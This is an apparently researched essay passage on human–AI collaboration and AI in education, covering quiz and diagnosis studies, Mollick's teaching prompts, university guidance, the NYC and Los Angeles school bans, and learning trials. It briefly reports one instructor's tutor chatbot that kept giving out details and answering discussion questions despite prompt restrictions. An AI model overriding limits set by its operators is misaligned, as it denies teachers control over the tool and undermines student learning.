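For example, suppose half of all patients sent for a certain X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI detects the same shadow and also estimates 60%. The chance is still 60%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow. But if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 3 to 2 by 3 to 2 and gets 9 to 4, or 69%.

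Both experiments used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than generative AI. Moehring points out that it is harder to say what the best possible use of a chatbot's answer would be. But chatbot users can presumably also count the same evidence twice. A teacher who half remembers reading about learning styles may feel reassured when a chatbot recommends teaching to them, although the teacher's memory and the chatbot's answer could both come from the same websites repeating the myth.

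*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a more encouraging study that did involve generative AI. It covered 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, in teams of up to three people and two AIs. On the bonus questions, the people first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving their final answer.

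The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and choosing perfectly between them would have raised that to 77.6%. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, so these teams clearly met the second standard, although the AIs were on average better than the people.

The conditions were admittedly favourable. The organisers wanted questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses, which leaves more room for each to help the other. The players were also experts, and they had two AIs to compare. In the decisions the researchers coded, whenever a team revised its answer because the AIs agreed with each other, the revision was right.

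By the researchers' count, the players still missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. These rates rose sharply when one or both AIs supported a wrong answer. If a team had the wrong answer and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to take the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. Decisions that relied on confidence scores were right only about half the time.

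Teams also had to decide whether to let an AI answer other questions without consulting them. One AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", 90% confident, when the answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AIs, but they usually muted them too late, after the AI had hurt their results.

The teams did get better with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75% by the end. That supports Mollick's view that people learn what AI is good for by using it, at least when they quickly find out whether the AI was right.

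### Which kinds of task favour pairing?

People and AI seem to work together better when making something than when choosing between options. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, but did better by 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing text or making images. The gain on creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. The reviewers' explanation is that creating something usually takes some insight, which the person can supply, and a lot of routine work, which the AI can do.

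In the Procter & Gamble workshop, AI users came up with better ideas but were worse at choosing among them. The BCG results look similar, since AI users did better on the shoe task and worse on the brand case. But the researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI users did worse because of the type of task or because the AI was wrong.

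Feedback may matter as much as the type of task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with feedback, especially if the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone.

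None of those experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them could be responsible. But the result makes sense, because an explanation helps a person decide whether to trust an AI only if she can find out which explanations go with right answers. Programmers often get this feedback within minutes, when they run the code, while someone using AI to write a five-year strategy may never get it.

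Pairing also helps more when the person and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. Their errors differed enough to cancel out. Such pooling works best if people form their own view before they see the AI's, as the quiz teams did.

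These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. Better models will bring more tasks inside the frontier, which should make failures like the brand case rarer. But people will also outperform the AI on fewer tasks, and pairing has worked best on the tasks where they do. A firm that found in 2024 that its staff did better with AI would have to repeat the comparison with a current model and add a group in which the AI works alone.

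## How has education guidance used the idea?

Unlike an employer who wants a marketing plan, a teacher who sets an essay mostly wants the student to learn by writing it, so AI can improve the essay and still defeat its purpose. Mollick and Mollick wrote guidance for teachers about this problem nearly a year before *Co-Intelligence* came out. Universities have since published guidance that recommends many of the same habits, though little of it credits Mollick. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States decided that most of their students shouldn't use generative AI at school.

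### Seven roles for AI

In *Assigning AI*, from June 2023, Mollick and Mollick describe seven roles that a teacher can give a chatbot, each with its own risk.

| Role | What the AI does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Teaches a topic directly | Its knowledge is uneven and it may invent facts |
| Coach | Prompts students to reflect and plan | Its tone may not suit the student, and its advice may be wrong |
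| Mentor | Gives feedback on work in progress | Students may accept mistaken feedback without examining it |
| Teammate | Offers other viewpoints and helps a team organise itself | It may make errors or clash with team members |
| Tool | Helps students get more done in the same time | Students may outsource their thinking as well as the work |
| Simulator | Plays out scenarios for practice | The scenario may be too realistic or not realistic enough |
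| Student | Explains a topic for the real student to correct | Invented facts and arguments may derail the exercise |

They worry most about invented facts when the AI is a tutor, and least when it plays the student. That makes sense, because someone still learning a topic has little to check the tutor against, while someone correcting an AI is already looking for errors. But they warn that even students correcting an AI may not know enough to spot its mistakes, or may back down if it argues.

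The teammate role is the closest to the collaborator idea, and it has a further risk that the table leaves out. People often avoid challenging their teammates, so students who see the AI as one may stop questioning it and let it take the lead. Mollick and Mollick tell students that "It's not a teammate, but it may feel like one" and that they don't have to consider its advice. This risk is a classroom version of Mollick's "interesting trap", and the paper has no evidence on how many students can avoid it.

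The paper gives less guidance on using AI as a tool than on any other role. It covers this use in one paragraph, with no prompt or instructions for students, although it calls it "in many ways the most exciting use of AI". This is also probably how most students use a chatbot when no teacher has assigned one, and it is the role in which they are most tempted to outsource their work.

### How the tutor prompt keeps the student working

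The tutor prompt is a set of instructions that a student pastes into a chatbot before starting. It draws on research suggesting that tutors help largely by getting students to explain ideas themselves. A high school student might use it to learn why there are seasons.

The chatbot should start by asking her, one question at a time, what she wants to learn, her level, and what she already knows. She replies that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. An ordinary chatbot would probably correct her straight away by explaining that the Earth's axis is tilted. But the prompt includes the instruction "Do not provide immediate answers or solutions to problems" and another to ask leading questions. The chatbot might ask her what season it is in Australia when it is summer in New York. She knows it is winter there, and works out that if distance were the cause, both places would have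 summer at the same time.

If a student gets stuck, the chatbot should give her a hint or have her do just part of the task. It should try to end its replies with a question, so that she has to keep contributing. Before it ends the session, it should ask her to explain the concept in her own words or give examples.

Nearly all of these instructions limit what the chatbot does for her. Mollick's advice for the workplace is almost the opposite, to treat the AI as a tireless coworker and ask it for thirty ideas instead of five. The advice differs because workers need the ideas, whereas teachers want students to be able to come up with them. Even in the prompt that has the AI play devil's advocate for a student team, the AI asks the team for alternatives and drawbacks, and suggests its own only if the students struggle.

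The prompt controls how much the chatbot tells the student, but it can't ensure that the information is accurate. If the chatbot made the same mistake as the student, its leading questions would reinforce it. Mollick and Mollick rely on people to catch such errors. They tell students to evaluate every explanation critically, and teachers to try to break the tutor before using it by asking outright for the answer and making typical student mistakes. They suggest not using the chatbot for topics it keeps getting wrong.

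In 2023 the tutor prompt worked on only two of the five chatbots in their compatibility chart, and the AI still sometimes failed to follow the instruction to ask one question at a time. Current models follow instructions far better. But no prompt can stop a student from asking for the answer in a second window. This is partly why students also have to hand in the whole conversation, with a paragraph on what they learned and whether the AI was accurate.

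### What changed in 2024

The 2023 paper included tips for teachers who wanted to write their own prompts, and Mollick and Mollick made this the main subject of *Instructors as Innovators* in April 2024. They argue that teachers can now build educational software without knowing how to code, by describing what they want in plain language, and that teachers are well placed to do this because they know their students. The paper includes "blueprints", which are prompts that help teachers write other prompts.

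Teachers also take on more of the testing. They should run a prompt many times, acting as a strong student, a struggling one, and one who refuses to cooperate or just demands the answer.

In the 2024 list of exercises, students might rehearse a negotiation, advise a fictional character, or write a case study with the AI for a classmate to review. The list no longer includes the AI as a teammate or general-purpose tool. In another exercise, students critique a scenario that the AI has written about groupthink, the tendency of groups to agree too easily. Checking the AI's work is the assignment itself, which probably works better than telling students to be careful, since a student who skips the checking has nothing to hand in. But it works only if students already know the topic. Mollick and Mollick say they need to know enough to spot and refute hallucinations.

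In the later paper, Mollick and Mollick are also blunter about dependency. They warn that students may rely on AI to do the work for them, "potentially leading to learning loss", and connect this to Dell'Acqua's idea of falling asleep at the wheel. They suggest, among other things, that students look back over a conversation and work out when they were directing it and when the AI was. But Mollick and Mollick present the exercises as demonstrations, not tested solutions, and call for rigorous research into what works.

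### Question it, and write down what you did

Other educators have written their own guidance. Two vice-deans at Royal Holloway, University of London, describe their AI Collaboration Toolkit for students in *Turn AI from a magic box into a tool to be interrogated* (Times Higher Education, 2025). Hanshaw, Brewer and Hunt's *How We AI* (2026), written for Los Angeles Pacific University, advises teachers on redesigning their courses. A University of Kentucky committee wrote UK ADVANCE's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Instructional Contexts*, first issued in 2023 and revised in April 2025.

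UK ADVANCE, Royal Holloway, and Hanshaw and colleagues all encourage students to question what AI produces. UK ADVANCE recommends teaching students to review all output for accuracy and to see it as only one possible response among many. Royal Holloway students complete a short self-check before submitting their work. It includes the question "Have I verified every citation?", but students can easily answer yes without verifying anything. Hanshaw and colleagues make pretending harder by having students submit a draft to AI for feedback and then write about which suggestions help and which miss the point. They also propose grading how well students verify the AI's claims instead of grading the AI's output.

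Under the guidance, students should also record how they use AI. Royal Holloway has a reflection journal in which students note the task, how AI helped, what they learned and how they kept the work honest. Hanshaw and colleagues suggest that students attach a log of their prompts and the AI's responses, and highlight what they kept, revised or rejected. In their sample grading scheme, the finished work counts for 60% of the mark, documentation of the process for 20%, and reflection on AI use for 20%.

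They think this kind of assessment captures learning that AI can't demonstrate alone. That seems optimistic, because a student can have a chatbot write a convincing account of how they revised their thesis about as easily as the essay itself. The records also take time to read. A teacher with 120 students who spends ten minutes on each record needs 20 hours for one assignment.

Students find it harder to fake understanding in conversation, and Hanshaw and colleagues include oral check-ins among their remedies for cheating. In Royal Holloway's example, a first-year student called Amara can explain her argument aloud when challenged because she built it herself.

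### Decide first, but decide what?

Education guidance is least consistent on whether students should think before or after they ask an AI. The order matters a great deal if people anchor on the first idea a machine gives them, as Mollick argued about The Button.

Hanshaw and colleagues tell students to attempt a problem before turning to an AI tutor, and to write a draft before using AI as an editor. But one of their model assignments begins with the AI drafting three possible thesis statements, and one of their remedies for over-reliance is to frame AI use as "AI as first draft, you as editor". If Mollick is right, the student should write the first draft and the AI should edit it.

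Students at Royal Holloway decide what job the AI will do, such as brainstorming or translating, before they "hire" it. For example, a student might ask for three angles on a case study, pick two, and write the outline herself. She would then have chosen what to delegate without yet forming her own view of the case, and she may never think of other angles.

In *A principled way to think about AI in education*, Finkelstein (2025) wants teachers to decide which work they and their students need to lead, given the purpose of the course, before anyone gives a task to AI. He questions whether a technology should get a task just because it can do it.

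Finkelstein's approach divides the work differently from Mollick's 2024 advice to keep what you do best, which leaves people with less to do as models improve. A student might keep writing essays unaided long after AI writes better ones, because the essay is meant to teach her to think clearly. Finkelstein doesn't present this as a criticism of Mollick, whom he cites for practical ways to use AI in teaching. He also leaves the hard cases open, such as whether learning the syntax of a programming language is still essential or now outmoded, and whether students need to write essays "independently" at all.

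### Say what the AI did

Royal Holloway sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Brainstorming and asking for feedback on a draft are green, and having AI write a full assignment is red. Paraphrasing difficult academic texts and generating references are amber, so students may do them only if they verify the results stringently and declare the use. Amara's 70-word declaration covers what she used AI for, what she verified and what remains her own.

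UK ADVANCE similarly suggests anything from a brief statement to a detailed account, which should name the tool, the model and the date. It recommends against using AI detectors to decide whether a student has committed an academic offence, partly because they can flag honest work and miss edited AI text. Hanshaw and colleagues reject detection software too. Without it, teachers rely heavily on students to be honest about how they used AI.

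In *From Prompt to Practice*, published in EDUCAUSE Review in March 2026, Carol Damm and Lance Eaton set out a framework for people who design and teach courses. Under it, teachers must also disclose their use of AI, in ways that depend on which of four levels it falls into. A teacher who has AI polish a few phrases needs only an internal note. If AI drafts some quiz questions, she should tell students so alongside the questions. If AI provides the main content of a lecture, she also keeps a log of her edits and how she validated the content. If it produces most of a course, she archives everything from the prompts to the final version and explains the AI's role and limitations to students. Damm and Eaton hope students will learn honest habits by seeing their teachers practise them.

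The levels are harder to apply than they look. Damm and Eaton disclose that they had ChatGPT and Claude draft sections of their article from transcripts of their meetings. They rate this as mostly "moderate" use, because the AI worked only with their ideas and wording and they kept reviewing the results. Someone who went by how much of the first draft came from AI could easily rate it "significant". Students face the same question when they decide how much AI use to declare.

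### Who credits Mollick?

Much of this sounds like Mollick, but similar wording is weak evidence that he influenced it, because many people noticed early on that chatbots make things up and that students might let chatbots do their work.

| Guidance | What it calls AI | Reference to Mollick |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Holloway's toolkit, in Times Higher Education | Collaborator | None; credits Clayton Christensen |
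| Hanshaw and colleagues | Learning partner, thought partner | None in the reference list |
| EDUCAUSE Review | Tool, "averaging machine" | None in the notes |
| UK ADVANCE | Tool | Recommends one of his posts and cites the jagged-frontier study |
| Finkelstein | Tool, technology | Cites him on implementation |

The document that uses the word "collaborator" credits someone other than Mollick, and the preferred term in both documents that refer to him is "tool". Christensen, a management scholar, argued that people "hire" products to do particular jobs. Hiring an AI for one narrow job is arguably closer to using a tool than to working with a colleague, whatever the toolkit is called.

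The phrase "human in the loop" isn't evidence of Mollick's influence either. UK ADVANCE attributes "humans in the loop" to a 2023 US Department of Education report, which describes a person who is "fully aware and fully in control" while technology multiplies their effort. That report came out before Mollick and Mollick's *Assigning AI*, which cites it, and well before the book.

The choice of word sometimes reflects a real disagreement about what AI is. Damm and Eaton write that generative AI "knows" syntax but not concepts, a much less favorable view than Mollick's and one that already looked dated when they published it. Yet they reach a similar practical conclusion, that a person with the relevant expertise has to answer for the result. The partner language at Los Angeles Pacific accompanies a more optimistic view. Hanshaw and colleagues argue that banning AI is unsustainable, and they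 thank Nectir, a company that makes AI learning tools, for its "partnership and collaboration".

### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

New York City and Los Angeles are trying bans on students' use of AI. New York's covers chatbots, tutors and other generative AI that students use directly, from preschool through eighth grade (when most are 13 or 14). High school students may use AI in limited ways, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) describes the ban as a one-year "pause" that affects about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students, with exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities and English learners.

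Los Angeles went further, restricting generative AI for students in every grade for the 2026–27 school year while the district develops new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*). *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, which surprised the school board and parents.

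The fullest account of the reasons comes from New York. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that supporters argue many AI programs have questionable academic value and can encourage students to rely on technology instead of thinking critically. Parent groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. The president of the teachers' union said schools should avoid new products until someone has properly vetted them. Teachers may still use approved AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but not to grade work, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans.

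Chalkbeat reported that city officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, so the ban looks more like a precaution than a response to measured harm. That isn't a decisive objection to the ban, because the Mollicks' classroom exercises were largely untested too. Trials are needed to find out whether students learn more with such exercises.

None of these reasons is aimed at Mollick in particular, and he shares the worry about critical thinking. In 2023, Mollick and Mollick warned of a "substantial risk" that students would use AI as a crutch. They recommend AI feedback only for students who already have some foundational knowledge and have seen examples of good work. The lowest level in their tutor prompt is high school. New York's ban therefore barely affects the exercises they designed, while the Los Angeles ban rules them out on district devices even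 for seventeen-year-olds.

Both districts have restricted AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but by that May New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). A ban is harder to enforce now that ordinary school software has AI built in. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name them. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and may be impossible.

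Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use chatbots at home. No teacher provides a prompt there, and nobody asks to see the conversation. Hanshaw and colleagues argue that leaving students to work out how to use chatbots on their own favours those who already have good access to technology and someone to advise them. Both districts still plan to teach AI literacy, which could reduce that advantage. The pause might also help if younger students spend it building the knowledge they will need to catch an AI's mistakes.

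## Do students who use AI as a collaborator learn more?

Students who work through material with AI tend to learn more than students who have it do the work for them. It is less clear whether they also learn more than students who don't use AI, though some large recent trials are encouraging.

In October 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, Mollick said that students who use AI as a crutch "don't learn anything", but that using it as co-intelligence increases their capabilities and keeps them in the loop. To test this, researchers have to take the AI away and see what students can do alone.

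### Why better work can mean less learning

Mollick told WBUR (2025) that people learn by doing the hard work, much as they get fit by exercising. A student who struggles with a proof for an hour has a better chance of managing the next one. If AI writes the proof for her, she can hand it in without getting that practice.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, turn this idea into a simple model. A student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If AI explains things well, each minute of reading teaches her more, which gives her a reason to read more. But if AI writes the essay, her effort no longer improves it, so she reads and writes less. How much learning she loses depends partly on whether she wants to know the material or just wants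 the grade.

Coursework marks can't show whether AI supported students' reasoning or replaced it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university proof course in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI help earlier than the other 78. Before the others got access, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could easily be chance.

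### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Turkey. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students there different kinds of help with mathematics practice. *PNAS* published the study in 2025, but the experiment ran in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it covered about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven, with four 90-minute sessions.

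One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, the same model with guardrails meant to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The table compares both groups with a third that practised without AI.

| Group | Practice, with AI | Later exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
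| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor's guardrails largely removed the harm but didn't produce a gain. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that students who practised on their own matched the GPT Tutor group's exam scores, even though they had the worst practice results and the GPT Tutor group had by far the best.

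*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that design can prevent the harm, because the researchers randomised the interface and not what students did mentally. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-designed chatbot makes students think. GPT Tutor also combined teachers' guidance with a refusal to give answers, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

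### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

Experiments that can show cause and effect are still rare. By the end of June 2026, a Stanford repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) identified only 52 with strong causal evidence, about 3%. Most of the newer ones involved university students rather than schoolchildren, and none of the 52 settles whether gains last. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article on the review, noted that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

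Averages from the wider literature aren't a safe guide to this question. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the audit found serious flaws in this research. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that the reviewers considered the papers fatally flawed.

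Walker and colleagues distinguish using AI for learning support, such as explanations or feedback, from using it to produce work, such as an essay draft. Learning support helped more often, but not consistently. In a trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone, teachers built a Google AI tutor into half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and their students gained about 0.26 standard deviations. In a United States trial with 6,997 students in grades six to eight, an AI tutor added to a mathematics practice program gave hints and explanations, but students got through fewer questions and showed no overall improvement on the delayed test.

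Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which all learners used the same AI tool, but researchers steered some towards working with it instead of having it do the work. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. For students who are going to use AI anyway, this is good evidence in favour of Mollick's advice.

It doesn't show that they need AI, though. In the Turkish experiment, one of those four, the steered students did only as well as students who had no AI. In another, with 344 pupils in England, those who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

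### Working with AI or handing over the work

AI can lower people's later performance even when it makes no mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the correct solutions to a set of fraction problems and put it in a sidebar next to them. Online participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". After 11 problems, the AI disappeared without warning, and participants had to do three more alone.

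They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who never had the AI. The analysis covered 585 people, and the session took about 15 minutes. The gap was bigger in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% to 74%, but that version's rules for excluding participants may have left more weak ones in the AI group.

Of the people given the AI, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People who said they hadn't used the AI did best, at 89%. All these groups had similar scores on a short pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation may explain some of the gap. Participants also had little reason to care about fractions, since wrong answers didn't affect their pay.

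Liu and colleagues describe current AI systems as "fundamentally short-sighted collaborators". A good mentor sometimes declines to help so that the student can try, while a chatbot nearly always gives the answer. If they are right, a student who treats the AI as a collaborator also has to decide, as a mentor would, when she should work without help.

Contractor and Reyes got a more positive result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. One group could use AI, mostly GPT-4o, and the other could not. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. More students in the AI group than in the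 other group also broke the rules on the first test, which probably explains a small part of the initial gain.

A research assistant then read the students' chats. Of those who used the AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. When students had the AI do the work, graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without it. That advantage was gone a week later, when the same students wrote unaided. The students who worked with the AI did better than the no-AI group on both tests, but their lead on the second was again only marginally significant.

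This is close to a direct comparison of collaborators with delegators, and it favours the collaborators. But the delegators were only about seven people, 9% of the AI users, and they chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

The 35-minute limit also matters. Most students used all of it with or without AI, but in ordinary coursework much of AI's appeal is finishing sooner. In an experiment with 85 Brazilian business students, which Walker and colleagues include in their review, those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it. The ChatGPT users scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. If AI made each hour of study 20% more productive, 3.2 hours with it would equal 3.84 hours without it, and the student would still learn about a third less than someone who studied for 5.8 hours.

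Something similar seems to have happened outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) analyses millions of interactions with a mathematics platform. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, older students working unsupervised after ChatGPT's release spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The data don't show who used a chatbot, but any other explanation would have to account for why pasteable problems were affected more than graph problems.

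### When teachers design the AI

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve learning over a whole term. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes on applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI aids, including coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would use the aids immediately and which would wait a term.

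Li and colleagues compared exam results with those from previous years. In exams without AI, students in the classes with the aids gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to the other classes. Averaging by class instead of by student gives 0.26. They cite a typical gain of 0.10 for school interventions and 0.47 for active learning in university science, so either estimate would be a substantial improvement. But the estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero or twice as big.

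The trial doesn't isolate the effect of collaboration. The average class used AI for three different teaching purposes, and the study was too small to show which worked. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial may compare teacher-planned use of AI with students' own use more than it compares AI with no AI. Instructors who redesign part of a course may also improve it in ways that have little to do with AI.

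Still, these results support the Mollicks' 2024 argument that teachers should build their own AI exercises. They provide less evidence about the advice to students, because much of the discipline came from the teachers, most of whom required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

Two smaller pieces of evidence point the same way. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutoring platform with students preparing for GCSE science, the exams British pupils take at about 16. Students with the platform averaged 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 students never took the final test, and more of these were in the group without AI,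 so the real gain could be quite different.

### The "brain damage" exchange

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, got far more public attention. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

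The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. According to Walker and colleagues, 83% of them couldn't quote from what they had written, compared with 11% of the other participants. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote alone.

Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to describe their findings as "brain rot", "harm" or "damage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The study does not show any of these, although its title refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into the study.

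Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their comment on the study that it needed about 159 participants. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They doubt that quoting is a good measure of learning, since someone can understand an argument without being able to recite a sentence from it. Participants who used a search engine quoted about as well as those with no tools, which counts against the idea that relying on a tool builds up a debt. Lower brain connectivity could also reflect a different strategy or less motivation. The study is reasonable evidence that people remember less of an essay they didn't fully write, which isn't very surprising.

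Mollick replied to the press coverage in July 2025 with *Against "Brain Damage"*, a post on One Useful Thing. He dismissed the idea that AI literally damages the brain but accepted the worry that students who outsource their thinking miss the chance to learn. He added that this can happen to students with good intentions, who ask for guidance but get the answer because AI's default is to do the work "for you, not with you".

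Mollick recommends teacher guidance and better prompts for classroom use. He cites an after-school programme in Nigeria in which students used a GPT-4 tutor with teachers' help and made large gains, though he notes that the comparison group had no programme. He also says correctly that a better prompt eliminated the fall in exam scores in the Turkish experiment. But he lists that experiment as evidence that AI can "greatly improve learning outcomes", which its exam results don't support.

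For writing and other creative work, Mollick's rule is "think first, write first, meet first". He writes a full draft of each post before showing it to an AI. This rule is more useful than advice to stay in the loop because it specifies when to bring in the AI. Trials of timing in education have had mixed results, though Mollick thought the research gave a clear answer. In one trial with 97 graduate students, those who had to attempt a debugging task before getting AI help learned no more than those who could ask for it immediately. In another, German students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better than students who had to wait ten minutes for it. Neither trial tested originality, which is a large part of what Mollick wants to protect.

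Mollick ended the post by telling readers that their thinking is "up to you", which is in tension with his point about good intentions. A student who asks for guidance, gets a complete answer and doesn't realise what she has missed hasn't made much of a choice.

### The novice problem

The novice problem is an argument that Mollick's advice suits students badly:

1. To use AI as a collaborator, you have to judge what it produces.
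2. To judge it, you need to know the subject.
3. Students don't yet know the subject, which is why they are studying it.

The advice is therefore hardest for beginners to follow. Mollick suggests that people start using AI in a field they know well, but a student taking her first chemistry course can't do that with chemistry. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, draws on earlier research to argue that non-experts lack the grounding to judge AI's contributions at all. PsyPost adds that students who rely on AI early may never develop the skills they need to check it later.

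Some experiments fit the argument. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In a programming experiment reviewed by Walker and colleagues, access to ChatGPT widened the gap between students with little prior knowledge and the rest. The Sierra Leone tutor also helped stronger students more. But in a Taiwanese programming course with 770 students, an AI tutor that adapted the order of exercises to each student especially helped beginners. Those beginners didn't have to choose the next exercise or check the tutor's choice.

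The second premise is too strong, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A student who can't solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can still put the chatbot's answers, 2 and 3, into the equation and see that both work. She can also run a program or look up a reference. She will find it much harder to check an explanation of why the method works, or to tell whether an essay has left out the main objection.

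As models improve, errors also become a smaller part of the problem. Students have always had to trust textbooks they couldn't check, and trusting a chatbot that is nearly always right may be no worse. But a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can do a student's exercises for her. In the fractions experiment, people did worse afterwards even though the AI had the correct solutions, so perfect accuracy wouldn't solve this problem.

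One reply is to add guardrails, which move some of the judgement from the student to a teacher who knows the subject, as GPT Tutor did in Turkey. But they don't always help. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Among 241 German pupils, a chatbot with added prompts about motivation or learning strategies produced no more learning than ordinary ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues suggest that the substance of the guidance may matter, since GPT Tutor used material from teachers and the other two systems didn't. Guardrails can also fail technically. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial changed the prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details" and answering the discussion questions.

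Even when guardrails work for novices, they give up part of the idea of AI as a collaborator, because the teacher decides for the student what help to accept. Leaving that decision to the teacher may well be right for a beginner.

Another reply is to teach the subject first and bring in AI later. The results for senior and junior lawyers make this plausible, though lawyers differ from schoolchildren, and experience may matter in other ways. It's hard to know when a student has learned enough, since she may be able to judge an answer about fractions long before she can judge one about probability. A teacher could decide topic by topic, for example by allowing AI only on last month's material. The trials described here didn't test this approach.

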